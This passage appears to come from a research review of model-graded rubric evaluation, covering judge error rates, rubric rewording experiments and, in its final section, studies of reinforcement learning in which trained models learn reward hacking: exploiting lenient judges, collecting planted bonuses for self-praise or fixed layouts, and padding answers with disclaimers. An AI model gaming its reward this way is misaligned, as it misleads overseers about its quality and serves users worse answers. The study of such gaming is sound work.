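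Some of the coding results are uncertain because only 145 of the 843 coding items were unmet. If these are spread evenly, the tools category has about 16 of them, and a single verdict on one changes a judge's score by about three points. Differences of that size between judges therefore mean little.

Judges can also become less accurate when they check several items in one call. On the coding logs, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy when checking four or five items at once, and several lost more than 20 points. On the research reports, the changes were small and mixed. Dücker and colleagues found almost no loss even with about 50 items at a time, but their judge could reopen the files at any point. The *CL-bench* judge gets a whole rubric at once but reads only the final answer, so the results on research reports are the closer comparison.

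### What the judges got wrong

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. A judge may accept an answer that satisfies only part of an item, or it may add a requirement that the item doesn't contain.

In one case of the first kind, an item required a table row to give a study's title, its statistical test and its finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In another case, GPT-5.4 checked whether a coding agent had merged its repetitive tests. It detected that the agent had merged some but missed that others were still separate.

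Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake with an answer that described filters for catching copied public code. It marked the item as unmet because the answer didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. The *CL-bench* judge may have made a similar mistake when it treated an example of a friendly phrase as a requirement.

Some judging mistakes come from applying a sensible norm instead of the written rule. One rubric item required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese, but the agent wrote in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, as the judge, accepted this because the user had written in English.

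Another rule required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the rule as met because the agent already knew the contents. The human label is "unmet", which is correct by the wording. But the rule presumably exists to stop agents from changing files they haven't seen, so the judge's reasoning has some merit. A judge scores higher on agreement with human labels when it applies the wording of an item, even if the wording doesn't match the item's purpose.

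Different judges tend to make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of the three judges in the table above and found that they overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. A panel of different models could therefore correct many of the errors a single judge makes.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A simpler way to test a judge is to run it several times on the same answer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports three verdicts for each item in samples from three sets of medical and scientific tasks. Any two verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.88. Agreement was lower, between 86.0% and 90.5%, on items that the tested model met in some attempts and missed in others. These items separate good answers from bad ones, so the overall figure slightly overstates how consistently the judge tells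 them apart.

These numbers measure stability rather than correctness. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, runs its judge three times on each item and uses all three verdicts. Like the majority vote in ContextGuard, this helps only with random errors.

RuVerBench shows that taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a judge worse. With nine votes per item, five of the six judges tested on coding gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points, mostly within the first five votes, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6. It was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the items, so the majority vote was always wrong on those items, while a single run would sometimes have been right.

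Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for the same problem on a larger scale, with 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. Their three test sets ask which of two answers is better, so the figures don't carry over directly to yes/no items:

| Test set | Raw agreement with the labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
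| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by an average of 38.6 points, but chance can't explain the whole gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Both figures could come from the same verdicts only if chance agreement were 69%, which is far too high for labels divided fairly evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. The raw figure excludes cases that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, much of the gap comes from the judges' trouble with ties.

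Their other findings don't depend on this. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one kind of material may do badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were both highly repeatable, with test–retest scores of at least 0.95, yet both strongly favored one position. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its preferred position 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

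A judge that checks one answer against one item can be biased towards "met" or "unmet", much as a judge that compares two answers can be biased towards the one in a particular position. Repeated runs would not reveal either bias.

### Which way judges err

Dücker and colleagues measured that leaning against the bankers' verdicts, after a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. They distinguish *over-acceptance*, marking an unmet item as met, from *over-rejection*, marking a met item as unmet. Their own judge, Gandalf, is an agent that can open the files and run code, and it can use different language models. They compared it with several other systems, including Agent-as-a-Judge, which follows a more fixed sequence of steps.

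These error rates follow from the counts they report. The F1 score is for finding unmet items:

| Judge | Unmet items accepted | Met items rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf with GPT-5.4 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.892 |
| Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.864 |
| Gandalf with GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.849 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge with Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6% | 9.7% | 0.702 |

Gandalf's F1 is nearly the same with Gemini 3 Flash as with GPT-6.1-Sol, but the two versions would suit different purposes. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the judge accepts very few rubric items that the answer fails to meet, but rejects about one in six that it does meet. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rejects far fewer met items but accepts about one in seven unmet ones.

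Over-rejection is most harmful under all-or-nothing scoring. The banking rubrics have 67 to 128 items, so a judge that rejected 16.3% of met items would fail almost every perfect answer. Over-rejection also misleads developers who use the list of failed items to decide what to fix.

Over-acceptance is worse when the judge is a safeguard. If a judge wrongly confirms that a drone plan includes the airspace request, the operator may launch an illegal flight. In training, over-acceptance can reward a model for faulty work, whereas over-rejection withholds a deserved reward and may slow the model's learning. Dücker and colleagues make this argument but didn't train any models to test it.

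If a benchmark is used only to rank models, errors in either direction matter less, as long as they affect every model about equally. A judge that is lenient towards one style of writing affects models unequally.

Judges are not consistently too strict or too lenient. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and more lenient about research, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. The expert who reviewed the *CXBENCH* customer-service runs found that the judge was too lenient more often than too strict. The *CL-bench* judge has instructions to grade strictly, so it may well wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepts, and the true solving rates would then be higher than the published ones. This is a guess, because the published checks don't separate the two kinds of error.

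### What a benchmark should publish

The most useful figures to publish are four counts: items that the judge and an independent human grader both marked "met", items they both marked "unmet", and disagreements in each direction. Readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa, balanced accuracy and both error rates from them. A benchmark that scores whole tasks should also give the four counts for tasks, because item agreement doesn't determine task agreement.

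Several other figures would help readers interpret the counts:

- agreement between at least two human graders who haven't seen the judge's verdict or reasons;
- separate results for each type of item, with the number of unmet items in each;
- separate results for each tested model, which would reveal whether the judge favours its own answers;
- agreement between repeated runs, labelled as stability;
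- the models' scores and ranking under a second judge from another developer.

Benchmark developers should also report how many items they removed as ambiguous before measuring agreement, because a high kappa may be due as much to that filtering as to the judge.

### Rule-system and procedural items

None of these studies reports agreement separately for the rule-system and procedural items in *CL-bench*, but several include similar items. The rules category in RuVerBench has about 340 items on safety, project rules and instructions about communication. The best judges scored about 89% on these items, close to their results on other coding items.

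The banking data include 123 items on the order and timing of steps or periods and 113 on accounting rules and conventions. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 7.0% of the order and timing items and 10.9% of the accounting items, compared with 9.2% overall. Its worst category was visual presentation, at 16.1%. So order, timing and accounting rules don't seem especially hard for a good judge with full access to the work. But a judge that saw only the log of the agent's actions was wrong on 16.2% of the accounting items.

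*CXBENCH* is closer to a procedural benchmark. An expert's review of 120 runs works out to 88% agreement with the model judge and a kappa of about 0.69, but the researchers had refined the judge on these same runs.

*CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on insurance approvals and patient care under a handbook of 1,290 documents. Claude Opus 4.7 votes three times on each rubric item, and the majority decides. The same model also generated candidate cases and plays the patients. If it misunderstands the handbook in the same way on all three votes, their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

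*CL-bench* itself would be a good place to fill the gap. To estimate an error rate of around 10% to within plus or minus 3 percentage points, researchers would need about 385 unmet items in each category and at least as many met ones. GPT-5.1 fails about a quarter of the items, so a random sample of 1,600 per category should be enough if the errors are largely independent. RuVerBench took about 12 hours of human work per 60 items. At that rate, the two categories would take roughly 650 hours, and probably more, because graders would have to learn each set of invented rules before they could judge whether the item itself was right.

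## Experiments that change the wording or layout of a rubric

Counting a judge's errors shows how well it applies a rubric, but not whether a different rubric would lead to fewer errors. To test this, researchers change the rubric or the way they present it and have the judge grade the same answers again. They then check which version produces verdicts closer to people's.

The human verdicts usually come from an existing dataset and were based on the original wording. These experiments can therefore show whether a new wording conveys the original meaning more clearly, but not whether it is a better description of good work, because a judge that correctly applied an improved item would sometimes contradict the old verdicts.

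Several of the experiments use rating scales, which need measures other than Cohen's kappa. *Krippendorff's alpha* works like kappa but allows any number of judges, and on a scale it treats a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings. It is the share of answer pairs that the two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

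### Clarifying disputed items

When judges disagree about an item, its wording may allow more than one reading. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a model can repair such items without any help from human verdicts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate items, unless the benchmark has already done so.
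2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) check a fifth of the data against these items.
3. A program ranks the items by how often pairs of judges disagree. It selects at most five items per rubric, and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected item once, after seeing the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it adds examples of answers that all five judges passed or failed.

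The judges then grade the rest of the data with the original and the edited rubrics. As a control, the editor rewrites the same number of items, chosen at random from those the program did not select. The control is needed because any gain might come simply from adding detail and examples.

Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before the evaluation. They predicted that the edits would make judges agree more with one another, that the edits would bring judges' judgments closer to people's, and that editing disputed items would raise agreement among judges more than editing other items. A fourth, exploratory hypothesis concerned differences between judges from the same company and judges from different companies.

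The data were 400 news summaries, 1,000 HealthBench verdicts and 360 chat replies, all with human ratings. The table gives the change in each kind of agreement. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so values in the middle column cannot be compared across rows.

| Data | Among judges, edited against original | With people, edited against original | Among judges, disputed items against random items |
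|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.074 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 | +0.003 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.005 | +0.007 |

Only the news summaries show a clear effect. The judges' agreement with each other (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control shows that the choice of items mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts barely changed. The 95% interval for that change is −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement or a slightly larger decline is possible. The drop on HealthBench is not statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons.

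The HealthBench result is also a weak test of the method because the editor changed only five of the 34 items. Those five covered 15% of the verdicts, so even a large effect on them would barely have shown in the total.

Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor without human verdicts can't know which reading the human graders had in mind. Suppose a library rubric asks whether the answer explains the charge clearly. Some judges look for a written calculation, while others ask whether a member would understand the explanation. If the editor changes the item to "shows the calculation", the judges will agree. But if the human graders meant that a member should understand the explanation, the judges may now agree on the wrong verdict.

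On the news summaries, average agreement among three small judges from different companies rose from 0.578 to 0.654, a larger gain than among the three Claude judges. So even if the editor chose readings that Claude models share, that can't fully explain the increase in agreement.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous items, then using a few human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those items should mean. They didn't test this, but it seems sensible and would need far less expert time than reviewing a whole rubric.

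### Adding examples and context

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving the judge more help than the original rubric provides. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded school essays on 13 traits, such as organisation and word choice, across three writing assignments. In one version, the judge received only the rubric for a trait. In another, it also received background on the assignment and three marked essays, one good, one average and one poor.

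The additions brought GPT-4o closer to the human graders on all 13 traits, raising tau by 0.012 to 0.110. For word choice in a persuasive essay, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama had significant gains on two traits and significant losses on three. The experiment always added the background and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects.

The same additions made almost no difference when the judges checked yes/no items about whether an answer had followed instructions. GPT-4o's tau went from 0.464 to 0.471, and Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.426. A likely reason is that the examples for these items came from different tasks with different items, whereas the example essays responded to the same assignment as the essay under review. *CL-bench* is closer to the yes/no case, since nearly every task has its own rubric. Examples from another task could show a judge how strict to be,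 but not how to apply the current task's rules correctly.

Including more marked essays in a rubric doesn't always increase a model's agreement with people. The original rubrics for overall essay grades came with 10 to 18 marked essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two assignments but raised it on the third.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to reduce agreement. Their evidence is weak because the three existing rubrics they compared also differed in the assignment, the age of the students and the kind of reading the grader had to do.

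### Wording that misleads a judge

An item can be clear to a person and still lead a judge to the wrong verdict. One HealthBench item is met only if the answer does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on an invented answer that consisted only of a question asking for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer should fail, then marked the item as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without an explanation. The judge must answer "fail" if it finds a question and then convert that into "true" or "false", so it has two chances to reverse the meaning.

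In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of wording on a much larger scale. They trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric items alone, without the answers. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Items that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and contained words such as "fail" and "not" more often.

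Being able to predict verdicts from the text of rubric items doesn't establish that the wording caused them. Some items are harder to meet, and their text often shows it. An item that requires an exact drug dose will fail more often than one that requires a polite tone, so even a flawless judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the text.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments. In the first, a model wrote two answers for each of 493 items, one meant to meet the item and one meant to miss it. The judge assessed both answers correctly in only 37.7% of the pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and judged both incorrectly in the remaining 17.8%.

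Those counts imply that the judge was right about 60% of the time on each kind of answer, compared with 50% for random guessing. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, while the best judges in Peng and colleagues' tests scored about 90% or more. Some of the errors may come from the answers, which another small model wrote, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The experiment is a good reason not to use a judge this weak, but it provides little evidence about stronger ones.

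The second experiment reversed the rubric item and left the answer unchanged. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. In nearly all the other cases, it marked both versions of the item as unmet.

A judge that marks both an item and its reversal as unmet is not necessarily wrong. If an item requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, a model might reverse it to "advises against seeing a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors meets neither version. Only a reversal such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor" guarantees that exactly one of the two is met. The result depends heavily on how many of the reversed items were of this second kind.

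Rubric writers can avoid the problem in the HealthBench item without any drawback by asking whether the answer requests more information and counting a "yes" as a fault in the scoring formula. The negative items in HealthBench and *LexRubric* already work this way.

### One item at a time or the whole rubric

The *CL-bench* judge receives all the items for a task in one call, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each item. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, compared the two arrangements on items about following instructions. They also varied whether the judge had to write down its reasons before the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy:

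| Judge | All items in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 69.9% | 77.4% |

Using separate calls and asking for reasons both helped, and for GPT-4.1, separate calls without reasons worked better than a single call with reasons. Judges' scores also became more similar. When three judges graded the same set of answers in one call without giving reasons, their scores for the tested model ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasons, the range was 62% to 74%.

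The way Pan and colleagues built the test set probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. They first had four judges check whole rubrics in one call and kept only the items on which the judges disagreed, so the test consists of items that had already proved difficult to judge in a single call. They then had the four judges check each remaining item separately. If all four agreed, their verdict became the correct label, so these labels come from separate calls. In a check of 160 items from the finished set, the labels matched human verdicts 85% of the time.

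People supplied the labels in Huynh and colleagues' data, so the data don't have this problem. On the items about following instructions, GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 with all items in one call and 0.464 with separate calls, and Llama's results were nearly the same. The judges strongly favoured "yes" in the single call. On the essays, separate calls were better for Llama on 11 of the 13 traits and worse on none. For GPT-4o, they were better on six and worse on four.

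Separate calls therefore seem to help, but the benefit depends on the judge and the material, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests. On *CL-bench*, they would require an average of 16.6 times as many requests, each including the answer again. Grading a few hundred tasks both ways, and having people judge the items on which the results differ, would show whether the benefit justifies the extra requests.

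Asking a judge for written reasons may not always improve its grading. HealthBench's official grading prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict. In Han and Kim's tests, grades from this prompt matched physicians' judgments less closely (F1 of 0.619) than grades from a prompt that asked only for a score (0.681). The prompts differed in other ways too, so the explanation may not be the cause.

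Splitting a rubric into parts has a further drawback when the aim is a single overall score. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- a single rubric for the whole answer;
- a list of items;
- a rubric broken down into a tree of smaller criteria;
- a rubric that a model has rewritten;
- a prompt that a program called DSPy has optimised automatically.

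The tests used expert-scored responses from four areas: school essays, long answers about biology, biology tasks for agents, and attempts to make models produce harmful content. The single rubric was the most accurate method overall. Compared with baseline model graders, it reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it also matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost, although that comparison came from a small pilot.

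The tree of criteria did consistently worse than the simpler methods. Rewriting and automatic optimisation often added noise or overfitted the prompt to the artificial examples used for tuning. The list of items offered no general advantage, but it may help small models or tasks with many separate requirements.

This does not contradict Pan and colleagues, who measured whether a judge gets each verdict right, while the RAND tests measured whether it arrives at the right total. Separate checks can improve the verdicts and still produce a worse total if the formula that combines them gives a minor fault as much weight as a serious one. An expert or a judge who scores the whole answer can take into account how serious each fault is. The RAND results are not a strong reason to abandon item verdicts for long lists like those in *CL-bench*.

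### Items written by people and by models

In all these experiments, the rubric's main content stayed much the same. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, varied the content by comparing rubrics that people and models had written for the same tasks. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which earlier datasets recorded the better answer. For each task, experts wrote two to ten yes/no items without seeing the answers. The researchers then measured how often a judge picked the better answer with no rubric, with one it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric:

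| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

People also had difficulty with model-written rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, human graders chose the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. This is the paper's most convincing result because it shows that the rubrics were at fault, not just the judges' ability to apply them.

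The model-written rubrics often checked the wrong things. In one task, the user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires pointing out that the rate is missing and asking for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. In another task, the user asks for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The experts' rubric rewards an answer that says so and offers a partial solution, but the model's rubric penalises that answer as incomplete.

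Sampling more model-written rubrics didn't improve Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, which stayed at about 57%. With just two of the experts' items its accuracy was 75.4%, and with eight it was 85.3%.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. The researchers looked for pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and kept pairs on which model judges had reasoned badly. Both choices make the test harder for models, which is why DeepSeek did worse than chance without a rubric. The models also wrote these rubrics without human help, while many benchmarks have people review the drafts. But a reviewer who sees only a list of plausible items may not notice that the most important one is missing.

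A model can also make a human-written rubric worse. Han and Kim cite a finding from ResearchRubrics, the benchmark of long research reports, that agreement with people fell when a model expanded the rubric items and rose with concrete examples. In Han and Kim's own experiment, the editor was told not to add requirements and rewrote each whole rubric once, and agreement changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The harm may therefore come from added requirements rather than rephrasing, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

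### Dropping the items that judges dispute

Instead of repairing disputed items, a benchmark can remove them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, calculate a score for each item from the number of answers on which all the judges agree:

item score = (answers with full agreement + 1) / (answers checked + 2)

The strictest version tested keeps an item only if it scores at least 0.8. If the judges check the item on 15 answers, they must be unanimous on at least 13. The method needs at least three judges but no human verdicts.

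| Tasks | Items kept | Kappa before | Kappa after | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 286 of 624 | 0.851 | 0.971 | Model verdicts |
| Financial evidence | 81 of 195 | 0.883 | 0.973 | Model verdicts |
| Legal tasks | not given | 0.604 | 0.743 | Human verdicts |

The two financial results are close to circular, since the method selects items on which models agree and then measures agreement with a model. The legal result, which uses *JudgmentBench*, is more informative. Its average rose because the method kept items on which the judges already agreed with people more often, not because the judges got better at grading any item.

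This kind of selection effect can be large. In Huynh and colleagues' data, GPT-4o would look like an excellent judge of overall instruction following if one kept only the answers that all three people had scored the same. Its tau with the human average was 0.792 for those answers, but 0.559 where two of the three agreed and 0.220 where none did.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the filter removes items that need judgement, but none of these studies had experts classify the dropped items. A stricter filter that Chen and colleagues used for comparison kept no items in one set of high-risk tasks and only four in a set of creative tasks. In the *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* data, judges were also less consistent on items that a model sometimes met and sometimes missed. A filter based on agreement would tend to remove these items first, although they do the most to separate good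 answers from bad ones.

Other evidence suggests that disagreement is a poor measure of how much judgement an item needs. In Han and Kim's data, judges agreed well on whether a chat reply was natural (alpha 0.768) or engaging (0.671), which are matters of taste, but less well on whether it was understandable (0.466). HealthBench physicians disagreed most when a conversation lacked information, and no more than usual when the medicine was uncertain. Some disputed items may therefore just be badly specified, and removing them would improve the rubric.

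The filter can also keep bad items. If all the judges are too lenient about the same item, they agree, and the item stays. On the legal tasks, the judges marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of items as met, while people marked 47.1%. Across the legal items, the correlation between the filter's score and agreement with people was only 0.127.

In a benchmark of rules and procedures, the filter could remove an essential item because judges find it hard to check. If judges disagreed about whether a drone plan requests airspace clearance at the right moment, dropping the item would raise their agreement but let illegal plans pass. Experts could mark the essential items before anyone runs the filter, and the benchmark could report how many of them the filter would remove. Essential items that it would remove need clearer wording, a code check or a human grader.

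Removing items that add little information carries less risk. Chen and colleagues also choose items by how well they separate strong systems from weak ones across the range of ability. On the financial decision tasks, 49 items chosen this way reached the target correlation with a reference ranking, while random selection needed 131. The reference ranking came from other items in the same rubrics, so the shorter set reproduces whatever the full set measures, including its mistakes.

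## Experiments that train models to score well on rubrics

Tests of filtered or reworded rubrics use answers from models that were not trained to exploit the rubric. Developers now use rubric scores as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, which removes that protection. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the training program makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the model writes more of whatever the rubric and the judge reward, including things nobody intended to reward.

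Training with rubric rewards can produce large gains. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% compared with training on rewards from overall ratings. But HealthBench is itself a rubric benchmark, so some of that gain could come from learning to satisfy rubrics.

Training can expose flaws in rubric scoring that hardly affect a benchmark. Suppose a rubric item requires the answer to cite the library rule that sets the daily charge, but the judge accepts any rule number. Few ordinary answers cite a wrong number, so the flaw would hardly change benchmark scores. A model in training, however, could learn to put a rule number in every answer and collect the point each time. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure doesn't.

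An answer can score higher than it deserves for two reasons. The judge may give credit for a rubric item that the answer doesn't meet, which a better judge could fix. The rubric may also omit something important, so that even a perfect judge could give a poor answer full marks.

### When the training judge is too lenient

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for both faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that the response met. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more.

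Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers to 300 test prompts per subject. The researchers looked at items that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
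|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score for the model's medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not part of the training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. In the run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316 and did not fall back. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate.

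Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a judge will grade answers that training has fitted to its mistakes.

The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers with verdicts from medical and science experts, its members had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both subjects, so the panel members matched the experts only about as closely as the judge they were checking. Some of the wrong credits in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may be the panel's errors. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is more convincing, since that judge was less accurate against the experts (0.75 to 0.76) and HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader, also declined. However, none of the four runs was repeated.

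### What lenient judges let through

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the item, the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and wrote a sentence explaining why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented and use the drone delivery task from *CL-bench*.

| Type of mistake | Share | What the item requires | What the judge accepts |
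|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the item | 36.0% | Request airspace clearance and wait for approval before launch | A plan that requests clearance and launches immediately |
| The answer only implies what it must state | 34.6% | State that the drone must turn back if gusts exceed the limit | Advice to keep an eye on the wind |
| The answer contains a related idea | 29.4% | Request clearance for the airspace over Sector 4 | A check of the weather over Sector 4 |

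In most mistakes of the first type, the judge checked only one of an item's two conditions. These mistakes made up 32.9% of all cases. Splitting such items, as the *LexRubric* principles require, should prevent many of these mistakes, though it would make the rubric longer.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but each of the three types made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in rubric checking itself rather than in one model's particular weaknesses. The similar shares could also come from the sorting, because the same two models sorted every case and may have biases of their own. GPT-5.4's instructions also stated that the judge had been fooled, so it could not conclude that the judge was right.

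The evidence is less varied than one would expect from the number of cases. With about 26 items per rubric, 300 medical prompts have fewer than 8,000 items in total, so many items must recur across checks and runs.

### Biases added on purpose

A real judge has many weaknesses, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known weakness. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's normal score whenever the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed layout, blessings, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with one bonus at a time, on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

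In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its normal score stalled or fell. The model that earned a bonus for praising itself ended with 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a model trained without a bonus. Since the bonus was the only planned difference between the training runs, this is good evidence that a judge's bias can cause the damage. But the bonus was large, and the researchers counted an answer as successful if its normal score was above 0.5.

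On the instruction-following data, the model began exploiting particular words at step 116, the fixed layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, the layout was slightly less common, and self-praise was much less common. The HealthBench runs followed the same order. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds more widely, models will be quickest to overuse the features that usually accompany good work, such as numbered steps and safety warnings.

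### Meeting the items and answering worse

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for the other fault, in which the judge is right about the items but the answer is poor. They used the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B and compared the trained model with the untrained one on 500 prompts. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

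| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly reward adding things. A model classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the points were for including something and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of "include" items met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

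The panel's instructions for the comparison "without a rubric" still amounted to a general rubric that values brevity. They listed the first five qualities in the table and required the judges to mark a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Some readers would put completeness first, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

### Changing how the verdicts combine

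*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation. When the reward is the sum of the rubric item scores, a model that misses the decisive item can make up the points on easier ones, so the formula itself encourages padding.

The experiments used HealthBench to measure coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual score, based on items written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of items that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical items raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' items, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

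The researchers then changed the reward and trained the model again, three times for each version:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, with one overall grade from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
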